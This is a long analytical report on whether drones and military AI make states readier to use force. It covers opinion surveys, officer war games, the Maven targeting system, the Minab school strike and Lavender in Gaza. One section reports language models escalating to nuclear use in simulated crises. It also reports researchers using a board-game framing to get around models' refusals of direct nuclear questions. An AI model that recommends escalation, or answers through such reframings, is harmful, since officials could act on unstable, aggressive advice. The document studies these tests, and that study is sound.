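Another objection is that losing a drone may be less likely to lead to war than losing a manned aircraft. If an enemy shoots down a manned aircraft, the pilot may die or become a hostage, and the public may demand revenge. A drone has no crew to lose, so leaders could let the incident go more easily. They could therefore use force more often and still have fewer wars. This objection is compatible with both premises, but it challenges the assumption that a lower threshold for using force leads to more war.

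The absence of a pilot also supports the argument that force will be used more readily. A leader who is willing to lose a drone will send it to places where the risk to a pilot would be too great, and the enemy may be less afraid to shoot at it. There will be more incidents, each less likely to escalate. If incidents become four times as common and each is a quarter as likely to start a war, the expected number of wars stays the same. Theory alone is not enough to determine which change is larger.

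Gartzke expects conflict to become more frequent but less decisive. A weak opponent avoids battles it would lose and tries to outlast the stronger side, which has little reason to stop fighting because it is losing little. Without pressure to escalate, the two sides may also feel no pressure to end the war.

Supporters of precise weapons object that this argument rests on comparing an AI-guided strike with no strike, when the real alternative may be a larger strike. During the air war over Yugoslavia, NATO pilots flew high to avoid Serbian fire, which made their bombs less accurate. A drone can fly lower, wait for hours and use a smaller missile. If a drone strike replaces a bombing raid, cheaper force means less destruction, even if leaders use it somewhat more often.

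Asaro accepts that a robot might spare civilians whom a cruise missile would have killed, if commanders had already decided to destroy the target. But he objects to judging the weapon by that case alone, because a new weapon also changes which attacks leaders consider. In Pakistan, the likely alternative to many drone strikes was no strike. The same drone's precision can reduce harm in one strike by replacing a larger attack, and add to it in another by making a new attack possible.

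Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu accept that drones make leaders readier to use force, but deny that this is always bad. In their 2013 paper, which Di Nucci discusses, they argue that fear of casualties kept the United States out of Rwanda during the genocide and weakened NATO's intervention in Kosovo, and that drones could make such humanitarian interventions more likely and more effective. Di Nucci agrees that a lower threshold for using force is not always bad, but asks whether the good interventions would outweigh the other wars that leaders would otherwise have avoided. Drones reduce the risk to a leader's own troops whatever the purpose of the war, so they help leaders with bad causes as much as those with good ones.

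Gartzke expects civilians to become more tempting targets when an enemy cannot reach any soldiers. He concludes that a war that harms only one side will tend not to stay that way. If leaders foresaw these attacks and fully accounted for them, the threshold for using force might hardly change. But leaders can see the savings from automation when they decide, whereas revenge may come years later, under a different government, and fall on people who had no part in the decision.

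## What studies of drones, war games and opinion show

Kant, Fearon and Gartzke reasoned about what leaders would do if using force required less sacrifice. Other researchers have tested the question on voters, military officers and, more recently, language models. They examine whether the public approves of using force, whether leaders decide to start fighting, and whether the fighting then escalates. The answers can differ for the same weapon, which might make leaders quicker to start a confrontation but slower to let it become a war.

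### Public approval

Kant expected citizens to be cautious about wars they would have to fight themselves. Researchers can test part of this idea with a survey experiment, in which people are randomly assigned to read versions of a scenario that differ in one detail, such as whether an aircraft has a crew. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the answers probably comes from that detail. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke used survey experiments to study whether drones raise support for force. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites their 2018 work and a 2014 study by Sarah Kreps for the finding that Americans are more likely to support sending drones than aircraft or vehicles with people on board.

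This supports the cost argument only as it applies to the lives of a country's own soldiers. It doesn't show how much the public cares about those deaths. Lin-Greenberg also cites research suggesting that people care more about a mission's aims and its chances of success than about casualties. Public approval is also only one influence on a leader, as May showed when she ordered strikes on Syria without asking Parliament.

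Opinion on AI itself depends on what the AI does. The polling company Ipsos ran a survey for *Beyond Killer Robots* in January 2026, with 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Role of the AI | No lethal force | Lethal force |
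|---|---|---|
| Supplies analysis | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for air strikes |
| Advises people during combat | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests options for attack |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units |

In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the AI took over more of the decision. Still, the system that destroys enemy units by itself scored below the scale's midpoint of 4 in only one country, the United Kingdom (3.89). The question described it as a defence system, and an attacking weapon might have scored lower.

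The best predictor of support was a favourable view of AI in general. Someone who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated its military uses 0.45 points higher on average. An extra point of hawkishness, meaning belief in military strength and in the need for war at times, went with 0.17 points more support. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were no less supportive of the six uses overall, but less supportive of the fully autonomous weapon.

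People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They may think their country cannot leave a dangerous technology to its rivals. The survey cannot confirm this explanation, because the researchers questioned each person only once and did not vary what people read about rivals.

These results suggest that public opinion would be a weak limit on most military AI. A government could avoid the strongest objection by keeping a person in charge of the final decision, even if that person did little more than approve what the software proposed. But people can find a use of AI appropriate and still oppose the war it would be used in. Respondents were not asked whether AI would make them more willing to support an attack, so the survey does not show that AI lowers the threshold for using force.

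### The decision to start

Some evidence suggests that decision-makers share the public's preference for drones. Lin-Greenberg cites studies that found American presidents and national security officials were more likely to support sending drones than crewed aircraft or vehicles. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make conflict more frequent. Dizikes (2025), in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, describes this as an argument about "moral hazard", in which leaders take more chances when they expect to lose only machines.

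Russia's behaviour towards NATO fits this argument. In 2025 it frequently flew drones into NATO countries, which usually tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. Both sides seem to have been more willing to take risks when no pilot could die. But without drones, Russia might have tested NATO's defences in some other way.

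It is harder to show that states use force more often because they have acquired armed drones. A state that expects to fight has more reason to buy them, so a simple comparison of owners with non-owners would exaggerate the effect. Suppose a group of states used force 20 times in the five years before they bought armed drones and 30 times in the five years after. If similar states without drones went from 20 uses to 28 over the same period, the drones would explain at most 2 of the 10 extra uses:

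(30 − 20) − (28 − 20) = 2

Dizikes lists the book's sources of evidence as war games, surveys, historical case studies and archives. These can show why a leader found it easier to send a drone, but they are a poor substitute for counting how often states with and without drones use force. The evidence that officials prefer drones is therefore stronger than the evidence that owning drones makes a state use force more often.

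### After an aircraft is lost

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison suggests that leaders react less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, but the two incidents may have differed in other ways.

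Lin-Greenberg ran war games to isolate the effect of having a crew on board. The 28 participants, who all had military experience, were randomly assigned to seven teams. Each team played a group of American military planners and had 30 minutes to plan a response to the same crisis. Katunia, a fictional country, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three were told that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

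None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three of the others did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, chance could have placed those three among the seven in

7! ÷ (3! × 4!) = 35

equally likely ways. Only one of the 35 matches the result, so the probability of getting it by luck is about 3%. Seven teams are still too few to estimate how large the effect is.

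The teams' discussions help explain the difference. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An officer on one of the three teams that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off," and two of those teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

The drone teams still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, so they proposed measures such as threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and a show of force. One team threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. Restraint after one loss may therefore not last if the losses continue.

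One objection is that the game compared a lost drone with four deaths, so it could not separate the effect of having a crew aboard from the effect of the crew dying. Lin-Greenberg addressed this with a survey experiment on 158 American military officers, who chose a response to a similar incident from a list ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the aircraft's pilot had been rescued.

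All these participants came from one country, and most were advising a commander rather than answering to voters. The war game also ended before Katunia could respond. But at least one elected leader has reasoned similarly. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone," and the United States answered with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

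A milder response to losing drones may encourage attacks on them. In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. This matches Gartzke's expectation that conflict will become more frequent but less decisive. The studies suggest that drones lead to more incidents and make each one less likely to escalate, but they do not measure either effect well enough to show whether there would be more or fewer wars.

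### Language models in simulated crises

National security staffs have begun to use language models, and companies are developing versions that help senior officials plan for crises and compare courses of action. Researchers have therefore tested whether the models tend to recommend escalation.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early and widely cited war-game test of language models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design, in which copies of one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases as far as nuclear use. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that its developer had not trained with human feedback. Companies have since replaced all five models,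 so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they told the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is thin, since they tested one model and ran each version of the game only ten times. Escalation still rose during the 14 days, though more slowly. And if adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt can make a model more cautious, an official could probably make it more aggressive in the same way.

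Newer models have not always been more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different, without seeing the other's choice. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

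Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won 75% of those with one, largely because it escalated much further. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser nuclear action, and a random accident built into the simulation turned it into all-out war. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

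The rules also rewarded aggression. Each turn, territory generally shifted towards the side that had escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would usually have lost territory, even if the same concession might have helped in a real crisis.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models each choose the last move in a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch always won, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Five models launched in nearly every version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more sensitive to the prompt's language. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Touchent used a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. The launch rates therefore don't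 show what the models would tell an official who asked openly.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest test, tested eight models as advisers to a nuclear-armed state in 76 crises, with no game to win. The models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

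GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these tests, with very different results.

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, no game to win | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long game, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Long game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One move, launching always wins | 93–100% of runs |

Part of the gap comes from counting games in one test and single answers in another. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two players 32 decisions between them. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one nuclear attack in a game would be

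1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48

or 48%. A tendency that looks negligible in a single answer could therefore matter a great deal in a long crisis. But the calculation still falls well short of 95%, so the rules and the wording of the scenarios probably account for much of the rest.

Other tests also show that models' choices depend on the prompt's wording and on which countries are involved. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play 3,604 games about American pressure on Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination returned escalation to near its usual level. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.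 In an earlier benchmark led by Jensen, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The two benchmarks used different models and measured escalation differently, so neither supports a general claim about which countries models treat as aggressive.

### From models to leaders

A language model has no family or political office to lose in a simulated war, and Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But he also points out that the world has had only 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, so human restraint may be more fragile than it looks.

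The most useful check is to give people and models the same crisis. Max Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024 with a war game about a crisis between the United States and China, and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their models' answers, and without that comparison a model's choice is weak evidence of what a president would do. Lin-Greenberg's officers, like the models, did not risk their lives in the game, but they brought experience of military service and a sense of duty to the dead.

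The simulations are better evidence about the advice that leaders might receive, and that advice is unstable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An aide who asks it five times has a

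1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67% chance of getting at least one such recommendation to show the president. A human adviser who had already said no would notice being asked again, and could warn others or resign. A model that starts afresh each time does not even know that it has been asked before.

### Drones without AI

Lin-Greenberg's experiments involved remotely piloted drones, which already keep crews out of danger, so adding AI would mainly save money and staff. Officers reacted mildly to losing a drone, and they may well react the same way to losing an autonomous one, since nobody dies in either case. But this finding is little help in judging whether saving money and staff would make a leader more willing to attack.

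The evidence on AI has the same gap. The nine-country survey measured approval of AI systems, and the simulations tested how models act as leaders or advisers. Neither compared human leaders' decisions with and without AI, so the claim that AI makes states start using force more often rests on the cost argument and an analogy with drones.

A variation on Lin-Greenberg's war game could test part of this claim. Some teams would have crewed aircraft, some remotely piloted drones and some autonomous drones, and each team would decide whether to launch an attack. If the teams with autonomous drones attacked more often than those with remotely piloted ones, AI would be lowering the threshold for force further than removing the crew already had. The opposite result is also possible, because officers may not trust a weapon they cannot steer.

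## Targeting software and the human who approves the strike

The US military already uses AI to choose targets during wars. Its main tool for this is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support software. A person still approves each strike, but that approval is an effective limit only if the person has the time and information to say no.

### From sensor to strike

Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS describes Maven in Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay" that merges satellite images and other sensor data with intelligence on enemy troops. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* says the system draws on more than 150 kinds of sensor, as well as social media posts. A strike then goes through about eight steps.

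| Step | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Merges the feeds into one picture | Which feeds to display |
| Detection | Scans images for troops and other possible targets | Whether the detection is correct |
| Nomination | Adds the detection to a target list and suggests priorities | Whether it belongs on the list |
| Choice of weapon | Compares available weapons, munitions and fuel needs | Which option to use |
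| Legal review | Summarises relevant documents | Whether the target is lawful |
| Approval | Presents the ranked list to a commander | Whether to strike |
| Strike | Passes the order to a unit | Whether to carry it out |
| Damage assessment | Helps to assess the result | Whether the strike worked |

Some targeting decisions take seconds. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer moves a detection into the targeting process with "left click, right click, left click". Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven cuts planning from hours or days to minutes.

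People at the start of the targeting process see more of the evidence than people at the end. An analyst who checks a detection can look at the image itself, while a commander mostly sees the output of earlier steps, such as a location, a description and a rank on a list. If the description is years out of date, the commander may have no way to tell unless the designers made the software show the age and source of each entry. The commander can ask for the underlying material, but that takes time.

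The amount of review also depends on the kind of target. Planners select deliberate targets in advance, and these are usually fixed sites such as bases. According to Albergotti's sources, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of deliberate targets compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers look at a target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A missile launcher that a drone spots on a road gets no such preparation, because it will soon move. The military has designed most of its targeting AI for unidentified and moving targets, where people have the least time to check the software's output.

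### The arithmetic of review

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* If people had reviewed all 1,000 targets during those 24 hours, the average time for each would have been

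time per target = (86,400 seconds × number of people reviewing at once) ÷ 1,000

That is about 86 seconds for one reviewer, or about 29 minutes for 20 people working in parallel. Other reasonable assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumption | Average time |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers at once | 29 minutes |
| 20 reviewers in two 12-hour shifts, so 10 at once | 14 minutes |
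| 20 at once, with three separate checks of every target | 10 minutes per check |
| 20 at once, starting 48 hours before the first strike and finishing as it begins | 58 minutes |

The number 20 is uncertain. Tech Brew writes that identifying targets took 2,000 intelligence analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that AI "apparently" helped reduce this to about 20 people in Iran. The comparison with 2003 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US 18th Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven, not from a count of the people who reviewed Iranian targets. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the study on the corps' more ambitious goal of helping a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". If 20 people divided those decisions among themselves, they would have 72 seconds for each, although not every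 tactical decision is an approval to strike.

The volume of strikes does not prove that the review was superficial. The military carried out the strikes in 24 hours, but it may have examined many of the targets months or years earlier. A target that analysts had checked thoroughly in January might have needed only a brief look in February to confirm that nothing had changed. The pace also fell after the first day. American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month, or about 430 a day (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). At that rate, 20 reviewers could spend more than an hour on each target.

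To judge the review, an outsider would need to know:

- how many people reviewed targets on each shift, and how many separate checks each target received;
- how many targets were deliberate, and when someone last compared each with a recent image;
- how long reviewers spent on each target, and whether they opened the original evidence;
- how many targets they rejected or sent back.

Even the share of targets that reviewers reject could be misleading. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are mistakes. Careful reviewers catch eight of them and so reject 0.8% of the list, while careless reviewers catch two and reject 0.2%. Without knowing how many mistakes the list contained, nobody could tell from these rates which group was doing its job. The military could find out by planting known errors, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

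Staffing also matters. If 20 people do work that once took 2,000, far fewer people can refuse to help with an unlawful campaign, notice a mistake or leak evidence of either.

### The school in Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, a little over an hour after the bombing of the country began. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes how teachers phoned parents after news of the first bombs arrived, asking them to collect their children. Some families were still on their way when the missiles hit. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

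Independent investigators agree on the main facts. The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological army. The building had once been part of the base, but Iran had fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade earlier. The Associated Press found that at least one American missile struck it. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had carried out the attack and that it amounted to a war crime. The mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and attributed the damage to Tomahawk missiles, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026). *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the mission also found that the United States had failed to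 do everything feasible to verify the target. American officials did not answer the mission's requests for information.

The US government has not accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose", but also that he did not think the United States had done it.

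Explanations of why the missiles hit a school come mostly from anonymous officials, whose accounts are consistent with each other. One told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who prepared the target had not received this information. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, dates the analyst's note to 2019 and blames computer systems that did not exchange information. In March the New York Times reported that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible and the targeting data outdated. Human Rights Watch responded in *Iran* (2026) that using such data broke the laws of war and was no "blameless mistake".

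Public evidence makes the outdated-data explanation more credible. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that anyone could have found the school with an internet search. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that its lists of protected sites were known to be out of date. Hegseth's cuts to the office had stopped updates to them.

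### How much AI contributed

Reports differ over whether AI contributed to the attack. O'Connor writes that several news organisations, citing American officials, have blamed "an over-reliance on AI" along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They say that the compound was a deliberate target on the long-standing list, and that analysts had either missed new walls and a separate entrance on satellite images or failed to enter public information about the school in the database. A reviewer who had noticed something odd in the last two days would usually have had computer vision software compare old and new images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone requested this comparison.

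This account is plausible, but much of it describes how the military normally selects targets, not what happened with this one. AI could also have played a part even if the account is correct. People may have made the original mistake years earlier, and software may then have moved the outdated entry through the later steps so quickly that reviewers had little time to question it. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that only copies existing tasks can make such errors happen faster. The records of who reviewed the Minab target, and for how long, would show whether that happened here.

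Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's position is harder to assess because accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder says Claude is part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti says it had the more limited job of scanning and summarising documents. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His uncertainty is believable, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude.

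Claude was one of at least two foundation models used in the war. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration told a court it had used AI from Elon Musk's company xAI to enable strikes on Iran.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings on Minab by 26 November, almost nine months after the attack. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked in March whether AI had a role, Central Command declined to comment because of the inquiry. Investigators delivered their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, which quotes an official saying that the failures went back years and needed further examination. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a July CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. In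 October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

### Lavender in Gaza

Maven's targets in Iran were mostly places and equipment. Israel has used software in Gaza to help identify people as targets. Those identifications are harder to check, because a satellite image can show whether a building has a playground but not whether a man belongs to Hamas.

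In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score for how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The army checked a sample by hand, found that the system was right about 90% of the time, and then allowed officers to rely on it. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Two of the officers said the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

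If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, it would include about 3,700 people who were not militants. And at 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 would take

37,000 × 20 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 206 hours

or about five weeks' work for one officer on a 40-hour week. These sums show how little labour such a check requires. They do not show how many people the army attacked by mistake, since it did not strike everyone on the list.

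The Israeli military rejected much of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. Its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently and confirm the attack is lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

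The two accounts agree that software organised information about individuals and that a person then made a check. They disagree about whether the software predicted who was a militant and how thorough the check was. The military's denial that the software made such predictions is hard to reconcile with a public lecture one of its own officers gave in 2023, later reported by The Guardian. The officer, head of AI at the signals intelligence agency Unit 8200, described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members by their similarity to known ones, but stressed that people made the final decisions. The thoroughness of the checks is harder to settle, because officers could spend 20 seconds on each one even under a rule that requires an independent examination. The six people who testified may not represent the whole army, but the military has not published review times or rejection rates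 that would contradict them.

*Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center report by a Harvard study group, describes Lavender and a related system called Gospel as tools for "high-precision targeting", but a system that locates a person precisely can still misidentify them.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, then tried to identify the aircraft in each of a series of images. After each answer, they might see advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and they could change their answer. The researchers also varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had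 been tested or trained.

People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. An army that gives its officers a short course on a new system could therefore move them from excessive suspicion to excessive trust. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Trained officers might check the advice more carefully, or they might have learned to trust a system that is usually right.

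Another experiment suggests that people defer even to useless advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had participants decide whether to fire a drone's missile at people they had seen only briefly. An AI then agreed or disagreed at random. The participants, again civilians, reversed their decision in more than half of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

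Military crews have made similar mistakes in combat. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether the classification was correct.

Deference is especially costly when the person is better at the task. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. The software has probably improved since. But on those figures, if soldier and software made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong only

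0.16 × 0.40 = 0.064

or 6.4% of the time. In most of the remaining errors they would disagree, which would tell someone to look again. A soldier who simply accepts Maven's answer removes that warning and is wrong 40% of the time. Human approval therefore adds most when the reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the machine's, but software that starts with a detection and asks a person to confirm it works the other way round.

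### The case that AI protects civilians

Defenders of targeting software can point out that people working without it also kill civilians by mistake. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. The Belfer Center expects AI to reduce misidentification, and describes systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians passing through an area or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites.

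Minab supports part of this case. Software that compared satellite images from different years, or searched the internet for the address of every target, might well have found the school. It could do this for thousands of targets in the time an analyst needs for a few. Central Command seems to agree. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), it has since tightened its targeting procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence.

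These arguments are about what AI could do, and militaries have released little evidence of what it has done. Albergotti compares the debate to the one over self-driving cars, which cause occasional terrible accidents but have far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Researchers can compare the cars with human drivers because they know how many miles the cars drive and how many people the cars kill. A similar test of targeting software would need the number of civilians killed per strike on similar targets, with and without the software. The Pentagon has published no such figures for Iran.

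A lower error rate could also come with more deaths. Suppose an air force hits 100 targets a day without AI and 2% are mistakes, but with AI it hits 1,000 a day and 1% are mistakes. Mistaken strikes rise from two a day to ten. Defenders of the software could answer that the air force would have hit the same 1,000 targets anyway over ten days, making 20 mistakes instead of ten. As with the drones in Pakistan, the effect on civilians depends on whether the software adds strikes or only speeds up a fixed campaign.

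The war with Iran provides some evidence for each possibility. By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, which suggests that striking quickly had used up a limited supply. But in November the war was still going on and Iran was still attacking American forces. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. A commander who judges success by the number of targets struck has a reason to keep adding to the list, however accurate the software is.

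The same technology can serve either purpose, and which one it serves depends largely on what militaries order from their suppliers. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. A warning that a building may be a school would also need to stop the strike until someone resolves it, because reviewers under pressure can dismiss a warning as quickly as they approve a target.

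## Military advantage between states

AI sped up the strikes on Iran but did not end the war or bring a decisive strategic advantage. Some researchers expect a state with a larger lead in AI to gain one, meaning that it could overpower all rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define the term more strictly, requiring that the state can also keep that position indefinitely. Other states' consent would then no longer limit its use of force.

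### From an AI lead to a decisive advantage

The argument starts with AI that can do AI research, because a country that has it can use each model to build a better one and pull further ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive". At ten times the normal pace of research, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress.

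This assumes that rivals can neither automate their own research soon afterwards nor steal the leader's models. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage cites a RAND finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled state attackers.

The lead then has to become military power, and there are four main routes.

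| Route | What it assumes | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | The state can test and build what AI designs before rivals respond | Testing and construction take years |
| Cyber attack | AI finds flaws faster than defenders repair them | Rivals can cut vital systems off from outside networks |
| Intelligence | AI can find hidden nuclear forces and keep track of them | Rivals can adopt countermeasures |
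| Mass production of autonomous systems | The leader in AI also has the factories and parts | Another country may have them |

Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead usually take a decade. A defender that builds this slowly might never catch up with an adversary whose research has sped up. But the adversary needs shipyards and test ranges too, so faster research helps it most with weapons that are quick to build.

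Cyberattacks avoid much of this delay because software doesn't have to be built in a factory. The most valuable target would be a rival's nuclear command system. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, doubts that even an early superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field) could disable a whole arsenal this way, because states can isolate these systems from outside networks.

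Submarines and mobile launchers protect a nuclear arsenal because an enemy can't find them all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could make them much easier to find. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the opposing view of Fearon, who expects countermeasures that would be hard even for superintelligence to overcome.

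A disarming strike would also have to be almost perfect. Suppose a state tries to disable 300 enemy warheads and has a 99% chance with each, independently of the others. The chance that it disables all of them is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

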